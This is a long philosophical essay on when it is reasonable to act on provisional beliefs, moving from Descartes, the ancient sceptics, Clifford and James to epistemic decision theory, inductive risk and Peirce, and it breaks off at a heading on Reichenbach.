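# Acting on provisional beliefs: when being temporarily wrong is a fair price for progress

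## What it means to act on a belief you cannot yet justify

A provisional belief is a view that a person treats as true for now but remains open to revising. People act on such beliefs all the time because they often need to act before they have the evidence. A doctor starts treatment before the lab results arrive, and a physicist may work for ten years on a theory that turns out to be false. Waiting would prevent some of these mistakes, but it can also do harm, sometimes more than the mistake would. Philosophers, decision theorists and psychologists have studied when it is reasonable to act on a provisional belief, and how a person who does so should regard the belief in the meantime.

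René Descartes resolved to discard every opinion he had taken on trust and readmit only those that survived examination. He expected this to take years, and he had to act in the meantime. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he compares his position to that of a man who has pulled down his house to rebuild it and needs somewhere to live during the work. He therefore adopted a provisional code of conduct with three or four maxims. The first was to obey the laws of his country, keep his religion and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the sensible people around him. One of his reasons for moderation was that if a moderate opinion proved wrong, he would be less far from the truth than if he had picked one extreme and the truth lay at the other.

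Scholars disagree about how temporary Descartes meant his moral code to be. Collette (2018), in *Descartes's Provisional Skepticism, Morality, and Epistemic Bubbles*, sets out the dispute over the French phrase *morale par provision*. On the traditional reading, which Collette defends, it means a stopgap. Michèle Le Doeuff reads it as a legal term for what a court awards a party in advance, so that the maxims are the first part of a morality whose details come later. On either view, Descartes lived by the maxims before he had proved them.

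### The travellers in the forest

Descartes's second maxim was to act resolutely and, once he had adopted an opinion, to follow it as steadily as if it were certain, even if it was doubtful. He compares this to travellers lost in a forest. They should walk as straight as they can in one direction instead of wandering about or, worse, staying where they are. They should not change course for slight reasons, even if they chose the direction by chance, because they will at least end up somewhere, probably somewhere better than the middle of a forest. He thought the same of opinions when action cannot wait. If we cannot tell what is true, we should act on what is most probable. If no opinion seems more probable than the others, we should still pick one and then treat it as certain for practical purposes.

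Walking in a straight line is good advice for travellers lost in a forest. From the centre of a circular forest with a three-kilometre radius, they can get out by walking three kilometres in any direction. If they instead doubt their direction every hundred metres and choose a new one at random, their typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of stretches they walk. To get three kilometres away, which is thirty stretches, they need about 30 × 30 = 900 stretches, or ninety kilometres of walking.

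Whether walking straight on helps depends on the forest, though. The forest has to end, and every part of its edge has to be better than the middle. Nobody can be searching for the travellers, or they might do better to sit still. Nothing on the way can be much worse than being lost. If there is a cliff to the north, a traveller who chose north by chance and keeps walking after dark will go over it. The rule against changing course for slight reasons allows turning round at the sight of a cliff, but that helps only those who see it in time. Descartes gives quite different advice elsewhere in the same book, where the danger is falling. He describes himself at the start of his inquiry as a man walking alone in the dark, so slowly that he will at least not fall. He also warns political reformers that a winding mountain road, worn smooth by use, is better than a straighter route over the rocks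 and down the precipices.

Following an opinion also differs from walking through a forest in that a traveller who keeps to the wrong direction still reaches an edge, while a patient who keeps to the wrong treatment may never recover. A reader of the *Discourse*, probably Alphonse Pollot, made much the same objection in February 1638, writing that the more we follow a false opinion, the deeper we go into error or vice. Descartes replied, in *Correspondence*, that he had asked for decisiveness in action and had left judgement undecided. He argued that the intellect makes no error because it remains free to regard doubtful things as doubtful, and continues to do so. He added that he meant the rule mainly for actions that cannot be delayed, and that he intended to change his opinions as soon as he could find better ones.

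This answers the charge of dogmatism, but I don't think it answers Pollot, who also worried about the action's consequences. Doubting the wrong medicine while taking it does not help a patient recover.

The intention to revise does more to limit the damage. Without it, a person who follows the forest maxim is merely obstinate. Descartes hoped to improve his judgements, so he refused on principle to make promises that would restrict his later freedom. He thought it a grave sin against good sense to commit himself to always approving of something because he approved of it now.

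Descartes confined all this to practice. In the search for truth he did the opposite and rejected as false anything he could find the least reason to doubt. The Austrian economist and philosopher Otto Neurath attacked that division in a 1913 essay named after the lost travellers. Howard recounts in *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge* that Neurath thought scientists are in the forest too. Every statement about the world depends on countless others, so nobody can establish them one at a time from nothing, and logic and observation can be consistent with more than one theory. Scientists then need some other reason to choose, which Neurath called an auxiliary motive. Hans Reichenbach, a fellow philosopher of science, thought Neurath's side greatly exaggerated the role of such decisions. But even a scientist who agrees with Reichenbach has to choose which theory to work on before anyone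 knows which is right.

### The charge that sceptics cannot act

Descartes told Pollot that he had written the maxim partly to head off the criticism that a man who doubts everything will be unable to decide anything. Stoic philosophers had already made this criticism of the sceptics who led Plato's Academy from the third century BCE and argued for suspending judgement about everything. It is usually called *apraxia*, Greek for inaction, and *Scepticism and action* (2010) states its core claim, that someone who holds nothing to be true cannot act.

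The charge rested on the Stoic theory of action. On this theory, something first appears to a person, for instance that there is bread on the table and that it would be good to eat. If the person assents, which means accepting the appearance as true, they form an impulse, and the impulse leads to movement. Without assent, they do not act. Stories about Pyrrho, the founder of a rival sceptical school, illustrate the point crudely. His friends supposedly had to follow him about to keep him from walking off cliffs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* treats such stories as unreliable and mentions another ancient report that he showed ordinary foresight and lived to ninety.

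Pineda Pérez sorts the Academics' replies into two kinds, those arguing that people can act without assenting and those arguing that they can choose rationally without certainty. In *Adversus Coloten*, Plutarch considers why a man who withholds assent goes to the bath and not to the mountain, or leaves by the door instead of running his head into the wall. He separates appearance, appetite and consent, and describes appetite as moving a person to act with no consent added. That may be enough to explain eating and bathing, but it is less helpful for explaining plans, which require a person to compare one course of action with another.

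Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BCE, held that we can act on a plan that seems likely to succeed without knowing that it will. Cicero illustrates this in *Academica* with a voyage. A wise man who boards a ship does not know that he will arrive. But if he is going only four miles, to Puteoli, with a reliable crew, a good helmsman and calm weather, it will seem probable that he will get there safely, and he can act on that. Cicero adds that the Stoics do the same whenever they sow a crop or marry. The sceptic can also answer questions about his duties, though he will say he does not know whether the number of the stars is even or odd, because neither answer seems probable.

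Cicero's "probable" translates the Greek *pithanon*, meaning persuasive or convincing, and Carneades attached no numbers to it. In his procedure, a person starts from what seems convincing, checks whether it fits with everything else that appears to be so, and then looks for anything in the circumstances that should undermine it, such as bad light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) explains that the number of checks depends on the time available and the importance of the matter, and that no number of them rules out error. It is still hard to see how anyone can recognise what resembles the truth without being able to recognise the truth, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as a major difficulty. Checking impressions against one another is at best a partial answer, since a consistent set of impressions can still be false.

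Carneades defended two accounts of the attitude that goes with such action. On one, the wise person never accepts an appearance as true, but follows it, and will say "yes" if asked whether the boat will arrive. On the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the wise person forms opinions but holds them on the understanding that they may be wrong. Nobody knows which account he favoured, if either. He left no philosophical writings, and Obdrzalek (2006), in *Living in Doubt*, asks whether the theory was only a move in the debate with the Stoics, though this would not affect how well it answers them.

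### Belief, credence and suspended judgement

Modern philosophers describe these attitudes more exactly by distinguishing belief from credence. To believe a claim is to take it as true. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who thinks rain and no rain equally likely has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A person can have a high credence in a claim without clearly believing it. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets should have a credence of 0.999999 that it will lose. Yet many ticket-holders would deny that they believe it will lose, and say only that it almost certainly will. Philosophers still dispute whether belief is high credence or something else.

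Someone who suspends judgement on a claim neither believes nor disbelieves it while the question is open. They have considered the claim, and their credence in it need not be exactly one half. A juror who has heard only the prosecution may think the defendant is probably guilty, with a credence of 0.7, and still suspend judgement until the defence has presented its case.

A working hypothesis is a claim that someone uses to guide action or inquiry without taking it as established. A detective who supposes that the burglar came in by the window, and so examines the sill first, may have no belief about how the burglar got in. Fallibilism is the view that any belief might be mistaken, however good the grounds for it. A fallibilist can still believe a great deal. Carneades's second account, on which the wise person holds opinions and admits that they may be wrong, is an early example.

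### Weighing chances against stakes

Carneades used the importance of a matter to decide how many checks to make, while decision theorists include importance in the choice itself. They assign each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it would be for the person choosing. To find the expected utility of an act, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add the results. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

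Suppose a merchant is thinking of sailing to Puteoli. Arriving is worth 100 to her, having to turn back is worth −50, and staying at home is worth 0. If her credence that she will arrive is 0.9, the expected utility of sailing is (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × −50) = 85, and she should go. At a credence of 0.4 the total is 40 − 30 = 10, so she should still sail, even though she thinks she is more likely to turn back than arrive. The break-even point is a credence of one third. If failure instead means shipwreck, worth −1,000, then even at a credence of 0.9 the total is 90 − 100 = −10, and she should stay at home although she is fairly confident of a safe passage.

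So a person can have good reason to act on a claim she thinks false, or not to act on one she thinks true. The cliff in the forest is like the shipwreck. The same reasoning explains why Descartes's travellers should keep going. At the centre all directions are equally good, but after they walk one kilometre north, the edge ahead is two kilometres away and the edge behind is four. This gives them a reason to continue north without treating "north is the way out" as certain.

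The calculation is only as reliable as the numbers in it, and someone who cannot justify a belief may also be unable to justify a credence of 0.9. This matters little if the merchant risks only having to turn back, because she just needs to know that her chances are better than one in three. If she risks a shipwreck, the break-even credence is about 0.91, so a small error in her estimate could reverse the decision.

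### Acting, believing and inquiring

A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis may give antibiotics at once and order laboratory tests. She is right to act even though she may not yet have grounds to believe the diagnosis, and she would be wrong to stop inquiring. People who argue about provisional belief often treat whether to act, whether to believe and whether to keep inquiring as a single question. The Stoics, for example, concluded that sceptics could not act because they refused to believe.

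The Stoics required assent before a person could act, while Carneades required only that a belief seem probable. Expected-utility theorists require that the chances and stakes, taken together, favour acting.

The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford argued that it is wrong to believe a claim on insufficient evidence, while the American philosopher William James thought it permissible in some cases. Other philosophers would let people use a claim as a premise without believing it.

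Carneades decided when to stop inquiring by considering the time available and the importance of the matter. Decision theorists compare the resources needed to gather more evidence with how much that evidence would improve the decision. Descartes meant to keep looking for better opinions even while he acted on the ones he had.

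## Clifford and James on whether to believe before the evidence is in

W. K. Clifford's case against believing too early begins with a shipowner who is about to send out a ship full of emigrants. He knows that the ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and he wonders whether to pay for an overhaul. He talks himself out of it by reasoning that the ship has come through many storms and that Providence will surely protect families leaving home for a better life. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

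In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), Clifford holds a shipowner guilty of his passengers' deaths even though the owner sincerely believed the ship was safe. The owner had reached that belief by stifling his doubts, and the evidence he had gave him no right to it. Clifford says he would have been just as guilty, only luckier, if the ship had arrived safely. Most decision theorists would agree about the decision to sail, since they too judge a choice by the chances at the time and not by how it turned out.

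Clifford condemns the belief as well as the voyage, though. He anticipates the objection that an owner could be certain his ship was sound and still have her examined, in which case the belief would do no harm. Clifford agrees that a confident owner ought to do this, but he thinks that a man who already holds a strong belief, or even wants to hold it, cannot investigate as fairly as a man in real doubt. The owner could avoid some of this bias by hiring a surveyor with no stake in the answer, but he would still have to choose the surveyor and decide what to do about a bad report.

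The shipowner's belief put other people at risk, and so did the belief in Clifford's other story, about agitators who spread false charges against a religious minority. Clifford extends his verdict to trivial beliefs by arguing that each belief we accept without good reason prepares us to accept more like it and weakens our ability to weigh evidence. He compares this with theft. The victim may never miss the money, but the thief has made himself dishonest, and a society of thieves is no longer a society. Similarly, Clifford says, a society that loses the habit of testing things will "sink back into savagery".

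Clifford also thinks credulous people make those around them less honest. If I believe things because they are comforting, my friends have more reason to tell me what I want to hear instead of the truth. He concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". The rule applies to the villager talking in the alehouse as well as the statesman. He says that a man too busy to study a question should not hold any belief about it.

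The argument from habit is a good reason to be careful in general, but a much weaker reason to rule out every exception. Someone who decides on thin evidence that the neighbour's cat is female has probably not damaged her judgement, and Clifford gives no evidence of how quickly credulity spreads from small matters to large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* points out that he needs to link a duty to have enough evidence for our beliefs with a moral duty to live up to that standard. Harm to other people is his best argument for the link, and it is strongest where they depend on the belief.

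### Acting on probabilities

Clifford's rule against believing on insufficient evidence still allows a doctor to give antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive. In the second part of the essay, he asks whether the rule would leave us afraid to put one foot before the other until we had tested the road. He replies that it is often our duty to act on probabilities even when the evidence does not justify belief, because acting and watching the results gives us the evidence that may justify belief later.

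A farmer who is unsure whether a new kind of seed will suit his soil can sow one field with it and know much more by harvest. Clifford's rule allows him to do this, though it forbids him to believe in advance that the seed will do well.

This only seems to contradict Clifford's earlier claim that we cannot separate a belief from the action it suggests and condemn one without the other. Clifford thinks every real belief eventually affects what we do, but that doesn't mean every action needs a belief behind it. The farmer has no belief about whether the seed will thrive, though he does believe its chances are good enough to be worth planting a field, and he may have plenty of evidence for that.

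If wishing to hold a belief is enough to spoil an inquiry, then the farmer's inquiry is compromised as soon as he has paid for the seed, because he now wants the crop to succeed. Acting on a probability may therefore carry some of the danger that Clifford saw in believing. The psychological evidence on how much is discussed later in this report.

James's reason for acting early also has limits. Clifford's shipowner could have learned from the voyage whether his ship was seaworthy, but the voyage put his passengers' lives at risk, and he could have learned the same thing from an overhaul in harbour.

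Clifford's standard of evidence is lower than his rhetoric suggests. He lets us draw conclusions about things we have not observed from things we have, on the assumption that nature is uniform. A burnt child dreads the fire because it believes that today's fire will burn like yesterday's, and Clifford accepts that belief. He defends the belief that there is hydrogen in the sun on the same grounds, although nobody could go there to check. On matters beyond the reach of human action and verification, he allows only hypotheses that help us ask more accurate questions.

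### James on truth and error

James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that we have two separate aims in forming beliefs: to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. He thought Clifford was telling us to put the second aim first, and he disagreed. A person who believed nothing would make no errors but would also miss every truth. A birdwatcher who names each bird at a glimpse will get more right, and more wrong, than one who waits for a clear view.

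James argued that we cannot use evidence to decide which birdwatcher to be, because it can show how likely the bird is to be a hawk but not how much being wrong would matter. He thought people who put avoiding error first were expressing a temperamental horror of being duped. He shared some of that horror but thought worse things could happen to a person. To him, Clifford sounded like a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

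James is a little unfair to Clifford. He describes Clifford as telling us to keep our minds in suspense forever, and quotes several of his sternest sentences but not the passage about acting on probabilities. Clifford was willing to send soldiers into battle, but did not want them to believe beforehand that they would win. He worried mainly about the passengers, not about being duped, whereas James defends a right to believe "at our own risk".

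James did not claim that people may believe whatever they like. He limited his permission to what he called genuine options, which are choices between hypotheses that are live, forced and momentous:

- A hypothesis is live if it strikes the person as a real possibility. This depends on the person, and James measures it by their willingness to act.
- An option is forced if there is no way to avoid choosing. "Take your umbrella or leave it" is not forced, because you can stay at home. "Accept this truth or go without it" is forced.
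- An option is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the choice cannot be reversed. If any of these is missing, James calls the option trivial. James's example is an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.

James also requires that the evidence and the intellect cannot settle the question. When all these conditions hold, he thinks our "passional nature" may decide, and in fact must, because leaving the question open is also a decision made from feeling and carries the same risk of losing the truth.

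The last condition excludes the shipowner, who could have settled the matter by having the ship inspected. But suppose the port has no dry dock and no surveyor, and there is a famine ashore. The owner must send the ship now or not at all, and nobody can find out whether she is sound. Sending her may well be right if the passengers are more likely to die on land. But he seems to gain nothing by believing that she is sound. His decision depends on comparing the risk of death at sea with the risk on land, and the belief would hide the risk at sea from him. He can send the ship without believing she is sound, and tell the passengers that nobody knows whether she is.

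James concedes much to Clifford. In science, he says, options are almost never forced, and we can wait to decide what to believe about nature. It made no difference to most of his audience whether they had a theory of X-rays, discovered only the year before, so they did better to keep weighing the reasons. Even in ordinary life, he thinks, the need to act is seldom so urgent that a false belief is better than none.

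James made an exception for discovery. He thought the most useful investigator was eager for one side to be right but equally nervous about being deceived, and that a person with no interest in the result was useless. Clifford thought an investigator who wanted one answer could not inquire fairly.

James was mainly concerned with religion, which he thought offered a good that a person could have now by believing and would lose by waiting as surely as by disbelieving. He compares the sceptic to a man who indefinitely puts off proposing to a woman because he is not perfectly sure she will prove an angel. Philosophers usually take him to mean that non-evidential reasons can make up for missing evidence. Holley (2014), in *Practical Considerations and Evidence In James's Permission To Believe*, reads him as saying that a pressing decision lowers the amount of evidence we need. This reading makes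 James easier to defend, though it fits awkwardly with his condition that the intellect cannot decide the matter. It also needs a limit, because the most pressing decisions are often those in which a mistake would be worst.

### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

James has a stronger argument for cases in which believing something helps to make it true. Whether you like me may depend on whether I assume you do and treat you accordingly. If I keep my distance until you prove that you like me, you probably never will. He also describes a train whose passengers let a few robbers loot it. The robbers can count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If every passenger believed the others would resist with him, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

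The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cancer patient who has read that people are more likely to survive if they firmly believe they will. It also notes that Clifford could reply that if the patient knows his belief will help, this knowledge is itself evidence that he will survive.

Whether the reply works depends on how likely the patient is to survive if he believes he will. Suppose the evidence is sufficient for belief only if it supports a credence of at least 0.8. If his chance of survival is 0.3 without the belief and 0.9 with it, the belief would be well supported once he held it, and Clifford would have little reason to object. If believing raises his chance only from 0.3 to 0.5, the evidence is still insufficient, although the belief might save his life. In that case, following Clifford's rule would leave his chance at 0.3, and James seems right to reject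 it.

The train is a weaker case for James. A passenger's belief that everyone will rise is self-fulfilling only if the others share it. If they don't, he stands up alone and gets shot, so he needs evidence about them before he acts. Whether a friendship forms depends largely on how I behave, and I can be warm to a new acquaintance while having no idea whether he likes me.

### A threshold for belief

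Later philosophers turned James's two aims into numbers. Suppose a true belief is worth R, a false one costs W, and suspending judgement is worth 0. For a person whose credence in a claim is c, the expected value of believing it is

c × R − (1 − c) × W.

Believing a claim has an expected value greater than 0, and so is better than suspending judgement, when a person's credence c is greater than W/(R + W), where R is the value of being right and W is the harm of being wrong. If R = 1, this threshold is 0.5 when W = 1, 0.8 when W = 4, and about 0.91 when W = 10. A person for whom W is 10 should therefore not believe a claim in which her credence is 0.8.

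On this model, Clifford and James could agree on all the evidence and still believe different things. At a credence of 0.7, someone with W = 4 suspends judgement and someone with W = 1 believes.

Richard Pettigrew developed this model in *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) and found that some values of R and W favour believing contradictory claims. Suppose R = 2 and W = 1, so that truth counts for more than error. A person who thinks a claim and its opposite equally likely would then do better to believe both than to suspend judgement on both. One belief must be true and the other false, so she is sure to gain 2 and lose 1. To avoid contradicting herself in this way, she must count error as at least as bad as truth is good.

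Even that does not keep her beliefs consistent. In a fair lottery with ten tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.9 chance of losing. With a threshold of 0.8, she should believe of each ticket that it will lose, although she knows that one will win. Nine of these beliefs are true and one is false, so under the formula they are worth 9 − 4 = 5, a net gain. Anyone who thinks a rational person's beliefs should be consistent will want more than a threshold.

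The formula also needs a credence, which a person with very little evidence may not have. For such cases Pettigrew uses a rule that weights only the best and worst outcomes. If the best outcome gets a weight of λ (a number from 0 to 1) and the worst gets 1 − λ, then believing a single claim beats suspending judgement when λ is greater than W/(R + W). This is the same threshold as before, with λ, a measure of optimism, in place of the credence. The rule partly captures James's view, since he wanted to let hope decide when evidence could not. But it puts little constraint on belief, because a sufficiently hopeful person could use it to believe either side.

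The American philosopher Isaac Levi, who treated deciding what to believe as a choice with its own aims, added that some truths are worth more than others. *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson, 2006) explains that Levi's inquirer wants new information that is free from error, and values it for qualities such as explanatory power and simplicity. For example, a detective has no use for the claim that a burglar got in somehow, even though it is almost certainly true. The claim that the burglar came in by the window is riskier, but it tells her much more. In the formula, the more informative claim has a larger R, so she can believe it at a lower credence.

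### Whether anything settles the weights

Cicero's sceptic would not say whether the number of the stars was odd or even. Most people would approve, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why. In *Belief Gambles in Epistemic Decision Theory*, Skipper imagines a Mr Hazard who sees no reason to favour either answer but picks one anyway, on the principle of nothing ventured, nothing gained. If being right is as good as being wrong is bad (R = W), the threshold for belief is 0.5 and his guess has an expected value of 0. Suspending judgement has the same value, so the formula gives him no reason to prefer it.

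W has to be larger than R to rule out the guess, but Skipper asks why it should be, if truth and falsity are all that matter in a belief. False beliefs may do more practical harm than true ones do good, but that can't be the reason in a theory that counts only truth. The philosopher Kevin Dorst has suggested comparing someone who suspends judgement on an evenly balanced question with someone who believes both answers. Surely the first is better off, which would mean that error counts for more. Skipper replies that we prefer the first person because the second is irrational, which is what needed explaining.

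Clifford can give an answer that these theorists have ruled out for themselves. He thinks error is worse because false beliefs and careless habits harm other people. This gives him a reason for a high W when passengers are about to board, but hardly any reason when the question is how many stars there are.

James also held that people may reasonably differ in how much weight they give to believing truths and to avoiding error. Thomas Kelly has explored a similar idea while arguing that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational attitude. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, illustrates it with two people who have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding error and has a credence of 0.6. Kelly suggests that each might regard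 the other as reasonable. He does not fully endorse the argument, and in a summary in *Online Papers* he calls the view that rational belief is a means to our cognitive goals "ultimately indefensible".

Horowitz argues that the idea fails for credences. Epistemologists often measure a credence's inaccuracy with a penalty, such as the square of its distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose the evidence makes a Democratic win 0.7 likely. A credence of 0.7 then has an expected penalty of (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21. For a credence of 0.6 or 0.8, it is 0.22. Other penalties are more or less severe on large errors, but under all the ones epistemologists usually accept, a person expects her own credence to do best. The cautious voter and the bold one should therefore both stay at 0.7. If they differ, they must have started from different credences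 before the evidence came in.

Some penalties would let their values make a difference, but they have bad effects. If the penalty is simply the distance from the truth, a voter who is 70% confident expects to do best by jumping to complete certainty, even if she knows that better evidence is coming in an hour.

This objection makes the threshold for outright belief matter less, though it doesn't change where the threshold is. Two people can both have a credence of 0.7 in a claim while one believes it and the other suspends judgement. If they also want the same things, then under expected-utility theory they should act in the same way.

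Pettigrew has since defended a version of James's view for credences. In his 2021 book, a person's attitude to risk affects only the credences she has before she gets any evidence, and the evidence then determines how they change. Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, objects that this permits the most cautious people too little and the boldest too much. Suppose the first seventeen birds you see on an island are green. You should now be fairly confident that the next will be green. On Pettigrew's account, the most cautious people start by treating every possible sequence of colours as equally likely, so they learn nothing from the seventeen birds. The boldest may start from credences on which seventeen green birds make a blue one very likely. If Schwarz is right, reasonable belief involves more than weighing truth against error.

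Schwarz also doubts that we have an independent grasp of R and W. He can make sense of them only by working backwards from what a person believes. Someone who believes a claim only when its probability is at least 0.8 has, in effect, a W four times as large as her R. But if R and W are inferred from her beliefs, the formula can only describe her caution, not justify it.

Forrester, in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, makes the related complaint that people who think evidence can support more than one attitude have not explained when or why it does. The threshold gives part of an explanation. If R is 1 and any W from 1 to 4 is reasonable, then reasonable people can differ about claims with credences between 0.5 and 0.8 and should agree about the rest. But nobody has shown why the range should stop at 4.

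### What a mistake would cost

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid such judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison, but we could accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

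Rudner's argument uses the same threshold, but R and W now stand for practical gains and losses. If the loss from a wrong decision about the buckles is four times the gain from a right one, the manufacturer needs a credence of 0.8. If the loss for the drug is 999 times the gain, she needs 0.999. Clifford's shipowner had evidence that might have been good enough for sending out an empty barge, but not for a ship full of emigrants.

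Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher and decision theorist, replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is rather than accept or reject it. Other people can then combine that probability with their own stakes. Suppose a laboratory concludes that a solvent has a 0.99 probability of being free of a dangerous contaminant. A paint maker with a threshold of 0.95 can use it, while a drug company with a threshold of 0.9999 should test it again. If the laboratory had announced only that the solvent was clean, it would have misled the drug company, and no single threshold for making that announcement would have suited both customers.

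Rudner anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.99 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99. Levi has a good answer. Suppose I am undecided whether a bent coin has a 0.4 or a 0.6 chance of landing heads, and think the two equally likely. My credence in heads is then 0.5. If having that credence meant believing that the coin's chance was 0.5, I would be rejecting both of the possibilities I am considering. Olsson reports that Levi concluded a credence is not a claim that can be true or false. If Levi is right, a scientist can have a credence without accepting any hypothesis about it.

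Jeffrey seems right about what scientists should report when they can, but Rudner seems right about much of the work that goes into the report. To arrive at 0.99, the laboratory had to assume that the instrument was working, that the samples were correctly labelled and that an odd reading was a fault. Its staff could in principle assign a probability to each assumption and carry them all through to the end, but in practice they take most of them for granted. It is sensible to check the labels more carefully when the solvent is going into medicine.

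Levi separately objected that Rudner does not distinguish between deciding what to do and deciding what to believe. Someone can believe that a drug is pure and still decline to sell it, and Levi held that only decisions about what to do depend on practical consequences. Henschen sets out this objection in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* and thinks Rudner's later defenders have failed to refute it.

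This is more of a problem for Levi than it seems, because he also held that a person who fully believes something no longer treats its falsity as a serious possibility, and that the same standard should apply in theory and in practice. Suppose the shipowner has a credence of 0.85 that his ship is sound, and his threshold for belief, set only by his interest in truth and information, is 0.8. He therefore comes to believe that she is sound. If he then ignores the possibility of sinking when he decides what to do, he has no reason to pay for an overhaul and is in the same position as Clifford's shipowner, though he formed his belief more respectably. Yet at a credence of 0.85, the overhaul was obviously worth having. Olsson notes an argument by Mark Kaplan that raising the practical stakes can apparently take away a person's knowledge, which would make it hard to separate practical value from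 the value of truth and information.

### Early action and early belief

Clifford and James agree that it can be right to act before the evidence is in. James describes a chemist who finds a hypothesis promising enough to spend a year testing it. Clifford would approve, since her experiments will produce the evidence she lacks. They also agree that she should stay willing to change her mind. Clifford says that nobody should treat an inquiry as permanently settled, and James thinks it a great mistake to hold any opinion as if it could never need correcting.

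Clifford and James would describe the chemist's state of mind differently. James measures belief by willingness to act, so he says she believes her hypothesis enough to spend a year working on it. Clifford would say she is acting on a probability and need not believe the hypothesis at all. Later philosophers would say she has accepted it for the purposes of her research. If she runs the same experiments and gives up at the same point in each case, the disagreement is mostly about words.

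Clifford and James really disagree when believing something could bring a person a benefit that acting without belief could not. James thought religion was like this. If belief is measured by action, he argued, someone who forbids us to believe also forbids us to act as believers would. Clifford can reply by distinguishing belief from action, because a doubter who thinks a religion probable enough to try can attend its services and see what happens. James would answer that evidence might be withheld forever from a person who came only to collect it. The cancer patient has the same problem if he must be sincerely convinced to benefit.

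James would let people believe on the evidence they have in such cases, but Clifford would not. Clifford expected the belief to make them worse at noticing if they were wrong, while James thought a person could be eager for something to be true and still fear being fooled.

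## The argument that repeated correction makes early errors acceptable

Clifford and James both wanted a person who acts early to stay willing to change her mind. Some later philosophers made this willingness the main reason for allowing her to act early. On their view, she can reasonably adopt a belief with little support if she uses a method that will expose the belief's errors. A cook who guesses how much salt a soup needs has no grounds for the exact amount. But if she starts low, because she can't take salt out, and adds more as she tastes, she will end up with roughly the right amount from almost any first guess.

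### Peirce on doubt and cheap tests

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, rejected Descartes's plan to begin by doubting everything. He thought that nobody can doubt a belief just by deciding to, and that real doubt needs a cause. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), he identifies that cause as surprise. Our habits of thinking lead us to expect something, and if it happens, the habits get stronger and we learn nothing new. A surprise upsets those habits, and we look for a hypothesis that would explain it. So for Peirce, a person starts with the beliefs she already has and revises the ones that lead her to expect the wrong thing.

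Peirce called this search for an explanation abduction. A hypothesis needs hardly any support at this stage because, he says in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), abduction "commits us to nothing". It only adds the hypothesis to a list of cases to try. The order in which we try them should depend on how much money, time, thought and energy the tests take. If we can test one hypothesis in two or three days and another would take a month, we should start with the quick one, even if it seems much less likely.

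Suppose an engineer wants to know why a machine keeps failing. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the cause is a worn bearing, which takes 3 days to check, and a 0.6 chance that it is a cracked casting, which takes 30. She will stop when she finds the cause. Checking the bearing first takes an expected 3 + (0.8 × 30) = 27 days, compared with 30 + (0.4 × 3) = 31.2 days if she checks the casting first. She should check the bearing first as long as its chance of being the cause is above 0.06. Nyrup's *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* develops Peirce's idea into formal models of which hypotheses are worth pursuing.

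Peirce would not have trusted the engineer's numbers, because he thought the likelihoods people give to untested hypotheses were mostly subjective. He would let them affect the order of testing only in extreme cases. For example, if a man claimed he could turn lead into gold, Peirce would decline to test the claim, saying he didn't have time.

Peirce also saw that correcting errors one at a time could take too long. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), he says that disproving a single hypothesis may take several able people their whole careers, and that some questions in physics allow infinitely many hypotheses. Even with only 1,000 possible answers and a month to test each, trying them in random order would take about 42 years on average to reach the right one. If a person guessed well enough to have it among her first ten, she would need less than a year. Peirce concluded that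 we should give up looking for the truth unless we can trust the human mind to guess right fairly early. He thought people had shown this talent in mechanics and in understanding how others think and feel. Elsewhere he still advised starting with the simplest hypothesis, partly because its predictions are the easiest to work out, so we can drop it with the least effort if it is wrong.

Peirce trusted testing as a procedure. *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2017) compares his view with the statistical theory of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, in which a probability describes how often a procedure gives correct results over many uses, not how likely a particular hypothesis is to be true. The two can be quite different. Suppose a laboratory's test catches 95% of contaminated batches of a drug and passes every clean one. If 80 batches in 100 are contaminated, the test passes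 the 20 clean batches and 4 contaminated ones. One in six of the batches that pass is contaminated, even though the test is working as it should.

A patient about to take a drug cares whether her own batch is good. Peirce largely set such people aside. In 1898 he described belief as a willingness to risk a great deal on a proposition, and said science had no need of it because science has nothing at stake in worldly ventures. His argument suits an inquirer who can wait for errors to be corrected better than someone who has to live with them in the meantime.

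### Reichenbach's posits

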